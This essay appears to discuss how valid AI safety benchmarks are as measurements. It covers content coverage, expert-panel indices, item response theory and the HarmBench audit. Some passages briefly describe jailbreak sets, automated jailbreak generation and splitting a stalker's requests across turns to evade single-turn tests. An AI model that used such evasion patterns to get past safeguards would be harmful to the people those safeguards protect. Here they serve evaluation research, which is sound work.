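| State explicitly which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |

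Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to find what kinds of fault exist, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as "indicative trends". They define safety broadly, as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their 210 benchmarks include Robo3D, which is about 3D perception, and WorldCuisines, which has questions about food from around the world. The percentages could be quite different for benchmarks that test only harmful requests.

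**Known risks.** Most of the benchmarks use fixed triggers for risks that researchers already understand, such as a published set of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into misbehaving). A good score is evidence that a model resists those jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that it will resist new ones, especially if the model's developer trained it on the published set. Another 33 benchmarks look for new examples of familiar risks. GPTFuzz, for instance, generates new jailbreaks automatically. Only seven deal with risks that safety testers have overlooked or that nobody had foreseen. Testers can't set aside items in a blueprint for risks that nobody has thought of, so testing only known risks is a fault in content validity only when a benchmark's developers claim to have covered more.

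Pass–fail scoring counts a rude poem and instructions for making a poison as equal failures. The test items may cover both kinds of harm, but the score does not distinguish between them.

A severity scale preserves that difference only if its levels have a clear meaning. Suppose model A has two failures, both rated 3 out of 5, while model B has one rated 1 and one rated 5. Both models average 3, but B is far more dangerous if a level-5 answer could kill someone and a level-3 answer could only cause embarrassment. Of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels, 14 have levels based on prior research, an industry standard, a usage policy or a similar source. In the rest, the levels came from the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or had no stated basis.

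**Single turns.** A single-turn test supports a claim about how a model responds to one message without context. A stalker might ask when a neighbour's train leaves, how to open her type of lock and how to turn off her doorbell camera, in separate messages that each look fairly innocent. A single-turn benchmark would leave 120 of the 200 places in the harmful compliance blueprint empty. Agent benchmarks may do better than the 68% suggests, since Yu and colleagues coded three of them, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Cybench, as going beyond single-turn interactions.

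Yu and colleagues write in their main text that 34% of benchmarks specify the risks they "uncover", but their coding notes describe this as specifying the risks a benchmark does *not* cover. Many of the other benchmarks received partial credit. If developers don't state what a benchmark omits, a reader who sees a 92% refusal rate can't tell whether the model refused to help stalkers or was never asked to. Unlike most of the other faults, this one takes a developer only a paragraph or so to fix.

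### Who decides what counts as safety?

Testers can't measure a metric's coverage until they decide what "safety" includes, and people disagree about that. A benchmark that covers everything on its developers' list may still leave out what matters to everyone else. Psychologists have had the same problem with social support. Haynes and colleagues report that by 1988 there were at least 23 questionnaires measuring it, developed from different ideas of what it includes.

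*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that benchmarks tend to reflect their creators' priorities. It cites Kraft, Simon and Schimmler's 2025 analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, which found that several had too many questions about men or Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. The creators' choices become hard to undo once others adopt a benchmark as a standard and developers build models to do well on it.

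People also disagree about how to rate individual answers. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Ali and colleagues in which men rated responses as less toxic than women did. A developer who takes a majority vote of the ratings is choosing, perhaps unknowingly, whose view of toxicity to use.

One reply is to measure something narrower than safety as a whole. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that construct validity becomes tractable "one level down", with constructs such as the tendency to decline harmful requests. People who disagree about what safety means can still agree on whether 200 items cover English-language requests for help with fraud, hacking and stalking. Haynes and colleagues similarly accept that an instrument can have good content validity for one definition of a construct but not for others.

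AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, draws its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. This defined domain made it possible to calculate how much of it other benchmarks covered, which could not be done for "safety" in general. The most comprehensive of three other benchmarks covered only 71% of AIR-Bench's detailed risk categories, and the comparison identified missing topics such as automated decision-making.

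AIR-Bench also shows how a stated domain can be incomplete. It uses only single-turn prompts, most of them written by language models with human review. A benchmark can cover every topic in its domain and still miss most of the ways people would raise them, so a domain definition has to specify how requests arrive as well as what they are about. The question of who decides what belongs in the domain also remains, since two-thirds of AIR-Bench's sources were companies' own policies.

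A tester could check whether a definition is precise enough by having two teams each use it to write 200 requests independently. If an agent complied with 24% of one team's requests and 9% of the other's, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the definition would be leaving too much to the writers' judgment.

The reply works for claims that stay within the stated domain, but it doesn't settle which domains deserve a test. Combining narrow scores for fraud, hacking and stalking into one safety score also requires deciding how much each matters, which brings back the original disagreement. People could also easily drop the qualifications and turn "complied with 7% of single-turn English requests for help with fraud" into "93% safe" in an announcement.

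Even a good definition can become outdated. Haynes and colleagues explain that 1960s systems for observing couples lost content validity as researchers learned how much nonverbal communication matters. A tester who wrote a harmful compliance blueprint before agents could use browsers would have had no reason to include the two tool columns, which now hold 150 of the 200 items.

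## What does it prove if experts say a metric looks right?

Suppose the tester has written the 200 requests for the harmful compliance blueprint and shows them to other people. A neighbour says they look harmful enough. A security researcher skims them and calls them a sensible set. Seven specialists in online crime read the tester's definition and rate every request for relevance. If they all approve, each kind of approval supports a different claim, though the tester might simply report that the test has "face validity".

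### Impressions and ratings

The neighbour's opinion is about face validity in the narrowest sense, which is how a test looks to people with no training in testing, including those who take it. Such opinions are mainly evidence of how people will receive the test, though laypeople can also point out confusing or upsetting items. Simply Psychology's *Face Validity* cites a 2004 meta-analysis of 86 samples and 48,750 people that linked the face validity of selection tests to how fair applicants thought the tests were. This doesn't show that the tests picked good employees. The test-takers in an AI benchmark are models, so the lay opinions that matter most are those of the customers, journalists and regulators who read the scores and may ignore a valid test because it looks silly.

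The security researcher knows more than the neighbour and might notice that one request is for something technically impossible. But nobody knows which requests she read closely or what she thinks harmful compliance includes. Her approval is a reason to carry on developing the test. Strokengine's *Face validity*, an entry in a clinical glossary, describes this sort of review as a form of content validity and counts clients among the possible "experts", which shows how loosely people use the terms. It says test developers typically rely on such reviews only in the early phases.

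Most psychometricians would count the seven specialists' ratings as evidence of content validity. The specialists all judged every request against the same definition, so the tester can report how many considered each one relevant. The ratings are evidence that these specialists think the requests fit this definition, but they don't show that a model's score measures harmful compliance.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether face validity, meaning that a test looks right, should count as validity. Mosier complained in 1947 that the concept was dangerous because it was "glib and comforting". An article in *Shiken*, a newsletter on language testing, quotes him and suggests that an obsession with face validity may be one reason so many language tests are badly made. Nevo's *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) is more positive. It proposes a definition with four facets and presents data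 suggesting that face validity can itself be measured validly and reliably. Roberts's *Face validity* (2000) also defends the idea as useful, with caution, for choosing between instruments.

Nevo and Mosier can both be right. A careful survey might show that 90% of customers find a refusal benchmark convincing, even if the benchmark counts apologies instead of refusals. Nevo's kind of evidence would make the 90% figure a reliable measure of customers' opinions. Mosier's worry is that the developers would then feel they had done enough to validate the benchmark.

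### Three ways to count the votes

Suppose six of the seven specialists call a request relevant. The tester can summarise their votes with any of three common indices.

Lawshe's *content validity ratio* compares the number of experts who approve, nₑ, with half the panel of N:

(nₑ − N/2) / (N/2) = (6 − 3.5) / 3.5 = 0.71.

Lawshe's ratio is −1 if no expert approves, 0 if half do and 1 if all do. His experts choose between "essential", "useful but not essential" and "not essential", and only "essential" counts as approval. The ratio would therefore be lower if any of the six did not consider this request essential to the test.

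The *item content validity index* is the share of experts who rate the item as relevant, usually by giving it a 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. Here it is 6/7, or 0.86.

Some of that agreement could be luck. The chance-corrected index, which *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set* credits to Polit, Beck and Owen, starts with the probability P that exactly A of the N experts would approve if they all tossed coins:

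P = N! / (A!(N − A)!) × 0.5ᴺ = 7 × 0.5⁷ = 0.055.

It then adjusts the item content validity index, I:

(I − P) / (1 − P) = (0.857 − 0.055) / (1 − 0.055) = 0.85.

With seven experts, the possible results for a majority are:

| Experts who approve | Lawshe's ratio | Item content validity index | Chance-corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
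| 4 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The same six votes out of seven can pass on one index and fail on another. The uncorrected index is 0.86, which is above a common minimum of 0.78. The corrected value is 0.85, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, though that scale is generous and rates even a bare majority of four as "fair". The Lawshe ratio is 0.71, which would miss the minimum of 0.75 that *Psychometrics of the Persian version of the COVID-19-related health literacy*, a study with eight experts, required.

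Chance agreement helps to explain the stricter standard. If eight experts each decided by tossing a coin, the probability that at least seven would approve is 9/256, or 3.5%. With seven experts, the probability that at least six would approve is 8/128, or 6.3%, so a panel of seven has to be unanimous to pass a conventional 5% test. Developers who wait for the ratings before choosing an index can pick whichever makes their items look best.

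Developers can summarise a whole test by averaging the item indices or by reporting the share of items that every expert approved. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of an assessment for people with dementia, points out that the unanimous share tends to fall as the panel grows. If each expert independently approves 90% of the items, the average is 90% regardless of panel size, but a panel of four will unanimously approve about 66% of the items and a panel of ten about 35%.

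### What a small panel can miss

One vote matters a lot in a small panel. *Development and Validation of Nutrition and Food Safety Educational Material* used four experts in its final round, so a single dissent lowered an item's score from 1.00 to 0.75, and its chance-corrected rating from "excellent" to "good". In a panel of seven, a second dissent lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.71, which is below the usual minimum.

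If the seven specialists were a random sample of all suitable experts, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would approve the item would run from about 42% to over 99%. They are more likely to be people the tester knows than a random sample, and a confidence interval does not account for selecting experts this way.

Comparing experts' ratings with coin flips can also make their agreement look more impressive than it is, because people who agree to review a colleague's test may be inclined to like it. If each of the seven experts had an 80% chance of approving even an irrelevant item, at least six would approve it about 58% of the time, and none of the three indices would reveal this leniency.

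Ratings of individual items also don't show what is missing from a test. Experts could give a perfect rating to every fraud request in a test that claims to cover all crime but has nothing on weapons. They need to see the test's blueprint and have a chance to say what it leaves out. They also need to see some scored answers, because relevant requests are no use with a bad scoring rule.

### Setting up a better panel

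Suppose the developers of the checkability score, the invented measure of how well an agent's written record lets a reviewer verify its work, want experts to review the score's four features. They could recruit ten people with different experience of such records, including programmers, auditors and someone who investigates software failures. Ten colleagues from one laboratory would be easier to recruit but more likely to share blind spots.

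The experts would all read the same definition and rate the features alone, before any discussion, because one confident speaker can sway the others. They wouldn't know who had proposed each feature or how any company's agent had scored on it, because an expert may rate a feature more favorably if she knows it makes her employer's agent look good.

The developers would also include some irrelevant features on purpose, such as a friendly tone or an agent's statement that it is confident in its work. Stated confidence is the more useful check because it sounds relevant but gives a reviewer nothing to verify. If the panel approves stated confidence, its approval of the real features is weak evidence that they are relevant.

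Before collecting any ratings, the developers would write down how they plan to use them. They might keep a feature if at least eight of the ten experts call it relevant, revise it and ask again if six or seven do, and otherwise drop it. They should also limit the number of rounds, or they could keep asking until the panel approved the feature. *Structured Supportive Dentistry Intervention Manual for the Oral Complications*, a study of a dental care manual for cancer patients, followed part of this procedure. Ten experts reviewed the manual independently, and the researchers used their comments to revise any component that scored below a predefined minimum of 0.78.

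### Panels for two AI measures

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, used expert ratings to build a questionnaire about how much users feel an AI system shares their values. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires, then reworded and filtered them until 274 remained. Seven experts read a definition of perceived value alignment and rated each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The researchers kept the 106 items with an average rating above 2.5.

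Hegemann and colleagues also asked the experts what was missing, and when they designed scenarios for a later study, they used suggestions such as varying the system's autonomy. The panel was less impressive. They recruited it through their professional network and required each member to have one peer-reviewed publication in value alignment or scale development. Two of the seven members rated their own expertise at 3 or lower out of 5 in both fields.

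The cut-off was also lenient. An item rated 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 averages 2.57 and would pass, although only three of the seven experts considered it relevant (an item content validity index of 0.43). If the experts had chosen their ratings at random, about half the items would have passed. Only 39% did, so the panel was at least fairly selective.

After the experts approved the items, Hegemann and colleagues used answers from 518 users to cut the 106 items to 15, and a further sample to cut those to 13. Most of these cuts don't mean the experts were wrong, because an item can be relevant and still be a poor measure. But the users' answers also raised a question about the definition, which divides alignment into values, goals and preferences. The answers instead fell into two groups, one about whether the system understood the user and the other about whether its actions reflected what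 the user wanted. The experts' ratings of how well the items fitted the definition couldn't show how users' answers would group.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication review 18 of the benchmark's 809 finished metrics. Each metric is meant to measure a behaviour that might help or harm a chat model's users, such as doing a student's work for her. The experts gave 297 ratings of simulated conversations, which are used mainly to check the benchmark's LLM judge, and 33 assessments of the metrics themselves.

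The experts gave the metrics a mean relevance of 3.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they judged the example conversations to be adequate tests in only 20 of the 33 assessments. They were unsure in ten and found the conversations inadequate in three. They also recommended changing the metric's label in ten assessments. A developer who reported only the relevance score would leave out the more useful result, because reviewers can agree that encouraging independent thought matters and still doubt that a particular conversation tests it.

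The review covered 18 of the 809 metrics, about 2%, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate the full set. Four of the 18 had four or five reviewers each, leaving little more than one reviewer for each of the others. For those four, the researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. Reviewers agreed least about "scaffolded learning", which means helping a learner reach an answer step by step.

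### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts may also disagree about what a good answer is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four chat models had given to fictional users with mental health problems. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples, the psychiatrists independently rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, without knowing which model had written it.

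The main measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or from error. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly a model states its limitations) to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised these values to 0.22 and 0.56.

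These values depend on the answers as well as the raters. If the four models wrote similarly cautious answers, there would be little real variation to detect, and even small differences between psychiatrists would produce a low correlation. But that can't explain the result for boundaries, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning agreement was worse than chance. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Rater A gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A rated 4. Since C hardly ranked the answers at all, the two were applying different standards rather than ranking the answers in opposite orders.

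Interviews after the ratings showed what those standards were. Rater C gave a high score for boundaries only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. More generally, A looked first for direct harm, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. B cared most about whether an answer would lead the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply could make them close the chat and never try again.

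Disagreement was also high on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation between ratings was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in their figures the deviation was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. All these differences are fairly small on a five-point scale.

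### Noise or a contested construct?

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists' scores differ because of coherent clinical philosophies, so an average reflects no psychiatrist's actual judgement. On boundaries, A's mean was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. The average of the two is about 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view on whether a disclaimer is required. Averaging would help if the psychiatrists differed because they were tired or misread some answers, since random errors tend to cancel out.

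Their case is strongest for boundaries, where C's stated rule explains C's scores, and weaker for the other factors. A scored higher than C in 52% of all comparisons and lower in 15%, but C may just be a harsher marker, as some teachers are without having a different idea of a good essay. The psychiatrists also explained their standards after rating the answers, so they may have been rationalising. They rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a week later.

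The claim that C's ratings were coherent also has a problem. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but later take C's high scores on the two harm factors to mean that C saw more potential harm. If 5 was the best score on those factors too, C was the strictest rater on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which is harder to attribute to a single outlook.

Researchers could change the design to separate these explanations. They could include some answers twice to check each psychiatrist's consistency. They could also have the psychiatrists write down their standards beforehand, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and test whether a third party can predict the ratings from those standards. For boundaries, they could ask whether the model says it is an AI and whether it suggests professional help, instead of asking for a single score. A and C would probably agree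 on both answers and could then argue about how much each behavior matters. Any disagreement that disappeared would have come from a vague rating scale. Any that remained would be about values, and a benchmark's developers should report it instead of averaging it away.

A larger panel would not settle that disagreement. By the usual formula, averaging ratings from about 32 psychiatrists would raise the reliability of the boundaries score from 0.087 to 0.75, which counts as excellent. But the average would depend on how many of them thought like A and how many like C, so choosing the panel would mean choosing the standard. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, caregivers and community health workers may have still other standards.

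### Agreement without truth

Experts who share a theory can also share its mistakes. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r, averaging their judgements gives about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts would. Seven experts whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore give about as much information as 7/4.6, or one and a half, independent experts. An agreement index doesn't measure this correlation, because it is 1.00 whenever all seven experts approve, even if they all studied under the same professor.

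Klaus Beck opens his discussion of the role of experts in content validation with a warning he attributes to Einstein: "If all experts are united, caution should be exercised." He wants explicit guidelines for using experts, above all in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. An expert panel in the 1960s might well have approved the couple-observation systems that neglected nonverbal communication.

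Experts may also agree on something they can't judge well. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Even if the three psychiatrists had agreed perfectly about which answers would endanger a suicidal user, that would not have shown they were right.

The checkability score could have the same problem. Ten auditors might all rate a complete list of the agent's actions as highly relevant because they were trained to start with one. If reviewers skip the list and go straight to rerunning the tests, it would get a perfect content validity index without saving reviewers any time. The developers would find that out only by watching reviewers work with and without the list.

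## Does the score reflect a single attribute?

Experts can judge whether each of the 200 requests belongs in the refusal test, but their ratings can't show whether models that refuse some of the requests also tend to refuse the others. A refusal rate can be calculated even if the requests don't measure a single tendency to refuse, just as a pupil's marks in French and swimming can be averaged although they measure different abilities. The rates alone are therefore not enough to conclude that a model with 92% has more of such a tendency than a model with 84%, though people naturally assume it does.

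Testers can check the assumption with a table of which model passed which item. In the invented table below, a model passes an item by refusing the request.

| Model | Write a scam email | Write a password stealer | Recite song lyrics | Copy out a novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| B | fail | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 |
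| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 |

Models A and B have the same total score but passed none of the same items. A bank worried about fraud would prefer A, and a music publisher would prefer B.

A difference in difficulty between the lyrics request and the scam email can't explain the table. If the lyrics request were simply harder to refuse, any model that refused it should refuse the email too, as C does, but B refuses only the lyrics. The two cybercrime columns are identical (a correlation of 1), and each has a correlation of 0 with both copyright columns. Two separate tendencies, one to refuse cybercrime and one to refuse to reproduce protected text, would explain this pattern. With only four models, it could also arise by chance, so a proper test has to allow for that.

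### Item response theory

Psychometricians use *item response theory* for this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, describe it as a family of latent factor models, which are statistical models that explain people's answers by attributes nobody can observe directly. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

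Here θ is the test-taker's *ability*, which for a refusal benchmark means an AI model's tendency to refuse. The item's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. Its *discrimination*, a, is how sharply that chance rises with ability. Researchers usually set the scale so that ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the scam email has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with an ability of 1 would refuse it half the time, a model with an ability of 2 would refuse it 88% of the time, and a model with an ability of 0 would refuse it 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the models with abilities of 2 and 0 would refuse it 62% and 38% of the time, so their responses to the item would be much weaker evidence of which model is stricter.

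A simpler one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination. A three-parameter version adds a floor, which is the chance that even the weakest test-taker will pass an item. Multiple-choice tests need a floor because people can guess. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lenient judge could have the same effect in a refusal test.

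All these versions assume a single ability. The multidimensional version gives each test-taker several abilities and each item a discrimination on each of them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σₖ aₖ(θₖ − bₖ))).

Model A might have an ability of 2 for cybercrime and −2 for copyright, and model B the reverse. If the scam email has a discrimination of 2 for cybercrime and 0 for copyright, and a difficulty of 0, A would refuse it 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. With only one ability and equally discriminating items, A and B would get the same estimate, and therefore the same predicted chance of refusing any given request.

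In an *exploratory* analysis, every item can depend on every dimension and the software estimates how strongly, while in a *confirmatory* analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which dimension. Adding dimensions nearly always improves the fit to the answers used to build the model, so researchers hold back some answers and test how well each version predicts them.

### The audit of HarmBench

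HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, combines five benchmarks into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Christopher Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could account for any part of that score. Four of the benchmarks looked like plausible measures of this tendency. On three of them, AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, mean pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so there were too few failures to analyse, though these tests might still distinguish between weaker models. That left only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, to analyse.

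The audit covered 81 models and 398 of HarmBench's 400 items. Of these items, 199 are direct "standard" requests, 99 are "contextual" requests that come with a longer scenario, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it a perfect mark. The researchers then hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest, repeating this process for a total of five rounds.

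They measured the predictions by *log-loss*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the prediction gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would score about 0.63, and perfect predictions would score 0.

| Version | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| One-parameter | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
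| Two-parameter, exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| One-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter, by type of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, by topic of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The fall from 0.470 to 0.258 overstates the case for three dimensions. The one-parameter version is a special case of the two-parameter version, so the two-parameter version should fit the visible responses at least as well. The audit's AIC values, which combine fit with the number of parameters, imply that it fitted them much worse. The software probably failed to find a good solution for the one-dimensional, two-parameter version.

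The best one-dimensional version, at 0.322, is a fairer comparison. Moving from that version to three dimensions raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%, and the improvement appeared in all five splits. The one-parameter results, which avoid the fitting problem, improve by about as much, from 0.330 to 0.263. The evidence against a single dimension is therefore good, but weaker than the gap between 0.470 and 0.258 suggests.

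The number of dimensions is less certain. Grouping the items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and harassment, predicts slightly better than grouping them into three types of request. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three types because that grouping is simpler, and they don't claim to have found the true number.

### What separates the items

The estimated abilities for standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. The estimated ability for copyright requests correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A model that never memorised a song can't recite it, so it can pass without any tendency to refuse.

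Copyright may therefore be the only odd part, with the other 298 items measuring one tendency. To check, the researchers removed the copyright items and compared a one-dimensional model with a two-dimensional one that separated standard from contextual requests. The two-dimensional model predicted better in all five new splits, but the average log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about 75% to 76%. For the one-dimensional model, they used the two-parameter version because it is a special case of the two-dimensional model. That version had fitted badly on the full set, so part of this small gap could come from the fitting.

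The audit therefore gives a strong reason not to read HarmBench's total score as a measure of a model's tendency to refuse, but a much weaker reason to split the dangerous requests further. Stewart and colleagues say that the second analysis does not establish two distinct attributes. Contextual requests are longer, for example, so the result may reflect some models handling long prompts badly.

A distinction that hardly matters can also improve prediction. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 models to MMLU's exam-style questions. Two dimensions predicted hidden answers better than one, even though models' abilities on science and technical subjects correlated at 0.965 with their abilities on the rest. The two abilities share about 93% of their variance, compared with 20% for HarmBench's copyright and standard requests, but about 14 million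 answers are enough to detect even a slight departure from a single dimension. A small separation can still matter at the top of a ranking. Paquin and Jain found that choosing the top 50 models by total score would leave out about 22% of those best suited to technical work.

A test with only one dimension might not measure a single attribute either. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, developers who spend more on safety training may make their models better at refusing both malware and fraud requests. The two tendencies would then look like one on the panel until somebody trained a model for only one of them. Stewart and colleagues adopted Borsboom's causal theory but didn't test for a cause, because the single-attribute reading of HarmBench had already failed.

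The result also depends on how HELM Safety scores HarmBench. A more lenient pass cutoff or different judges could change the pattern. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method.

### Equal ability, different developers

If HarmBench measures only a tendency to refuse, two models that are equally inclined to refuse should be equally likely to pass any item, whoever built them. When they aren't, psychometricians call it *differential item functioning*. For example, a maths question about cricket might be harder for American pupils than for equally able Indian pupils.

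A difference in average scores between two developers' models doesn't by itself show differential functioning. If developer X's models usually refuse to write a scam email and developer Y's usually don't, X's models may just be stricter about everything. The Mantel-Haenszel test accounts for this by comparing only models of similar ability. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) reports that Holland and Thayer brought the method into testing from biostatistics in 1988. The invented figures below are for one item.

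| Ability band | X: pass | X: fail | Y: pass | Y: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| High | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For each band, the tester multiplies X's passes by Y's fails and divides by the 12 models in the band. The tester adds up the results, does the same with X's fails and Y's passes, and divides the first sum by the second:

(3 × 5/12 + 5 × 3/12) / (3 × 1/12 + 1 × 3/12) = 2.5 / 0.5 = 5.

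At equal ability, the odds of passing this item are five times as high for X's models as for Y's. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, but a ratio of 5 doesn't prove the item is unfair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls differential functioning a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias, since the item may reflect a real difference in something the test is supposed to cover.

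Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 in this way, using three ability bands. To decide which items to flag, they simulated 5,000 response tables with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged a real item only if it was more extreme than 95% of these simulated items.

Matching models on the single HarmBench score flagged 13 items, while matching them on separate scores for standard, contextual and copyright requests flagged only one, a contextual item. A second method, which treats ability as continuous instead of dividing it into bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with the separate scores. Comparing closed-weight with open-weight models flagged no items under either kind of matching, although the two groups' average pass rates were 78% and 51%.

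One explanation is that the single score mixed different abilities. Suppose an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model have the same total, but one is stricter on copyright and the other on cybercrime. The models will appear to differ on individual copyright and cybercrime items if we match them on the total score. The difference on the copyright items may disappear if we match them on copyright alone.

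But that fall in the number of flags does not show that the developers' models behave alike. Suppose Anthropic had trained its models to be stricter on every copyright request. They would pass more copyright items, which would raise their copyright scores. The test would then match them with equally strict OpenAI models, and no single item would stand out, because the ability estimate would already reflect the difference between developers. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the fall as evidence that developer differences are absent.

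Their tables also show signs of remaining differences. With a looser cutoff, set for each item separately, they flagged 94 of the 398 items under the single score and 50 after matching by type of request. Chance alone would produce about 20 flags on average. When they matched by topic instead, two cybercrime items were still flagged under the strict cutoff. The strict test could also easily miss moderate differences, because the 11 Anthropic models were spread over three bands.

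The 13 items make up 3.3% of HarmBench, so they could matter to a close comparison such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose average scores are only 2.3 percentage points apart. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied this problem by rescoring models on five capability benchmarks. They used the half of the items that differed least between families such as Llama and Qwen, while keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same. The overall rankings barely changed. But among pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. With equally short sets of items chosen at random, only 11% to 25% did. Zheng and Yang claim only that such small gaps depend on which items a benchmark includes, not that the new order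 is more accurate.

Testers can also compare languages instead of developers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, on average across ten languages, 48% of items in a maths benchmark functioned differently than in English. On MMLU the average was 32%, and for Swahili it was 69%. Neither benchmark tests refusals, but the results are a reason to check a translated safety benchmark before comparing its scores with the English ones.

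### Are 81 models really 81 test-takers?

Item response theory developed alongside exams that thousands of people take separately. AI models are fewer and more closely related than those test takers. The 81 models in HELM Safety include DeepSeek-R1 twice, with its reasoning shown and with it hidden, and Claude Opus 4 twice, with and without extended thinking. The MMLU panel is even more repetitive. Paquin and Jain found that only 869 of its 1,000 models were distinct, and that these came from 50 combinations of base family and size.

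If Anthropic used similar refusal training for all 11 of its models, one quirk of that training could appear in every model and look like 11 separate pieces of evidence. Stewart and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of flags under the single score. Their simulations don't correct for it, because the simulated models respond independently once their abilities are fixed.

If the quirks of 11 models correlate at 0.5, the formula for correlated experts implies that they provide about as much information as 1.8 independent models (11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5)). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine LLM judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and finds that they are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for the models in the HarmBench audit.

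Treating each developer as one test-taker might not be enough to account for similarities between models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Similar training text or features of the questions could explain this. Refusals might follow a different pattern, since each developer decides what its models should decline.

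Related models also make the HarmBench predictions easier. Stewart and colleagues hid individual responses rather than whole models, so a near-copy of a model could help predict its hidden answers. One of the dimensions could even reflect the habits of a single large developer. A stricter test would hide every model from one developer and predict their answers from other developers' models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues came closer to this in an analysis of eight safety benchmarks by hiding all of a model's responses at once. Two dimensions still predicted much better than one, and three somewhat better than two, although models related to the hidden one could remain in the data.

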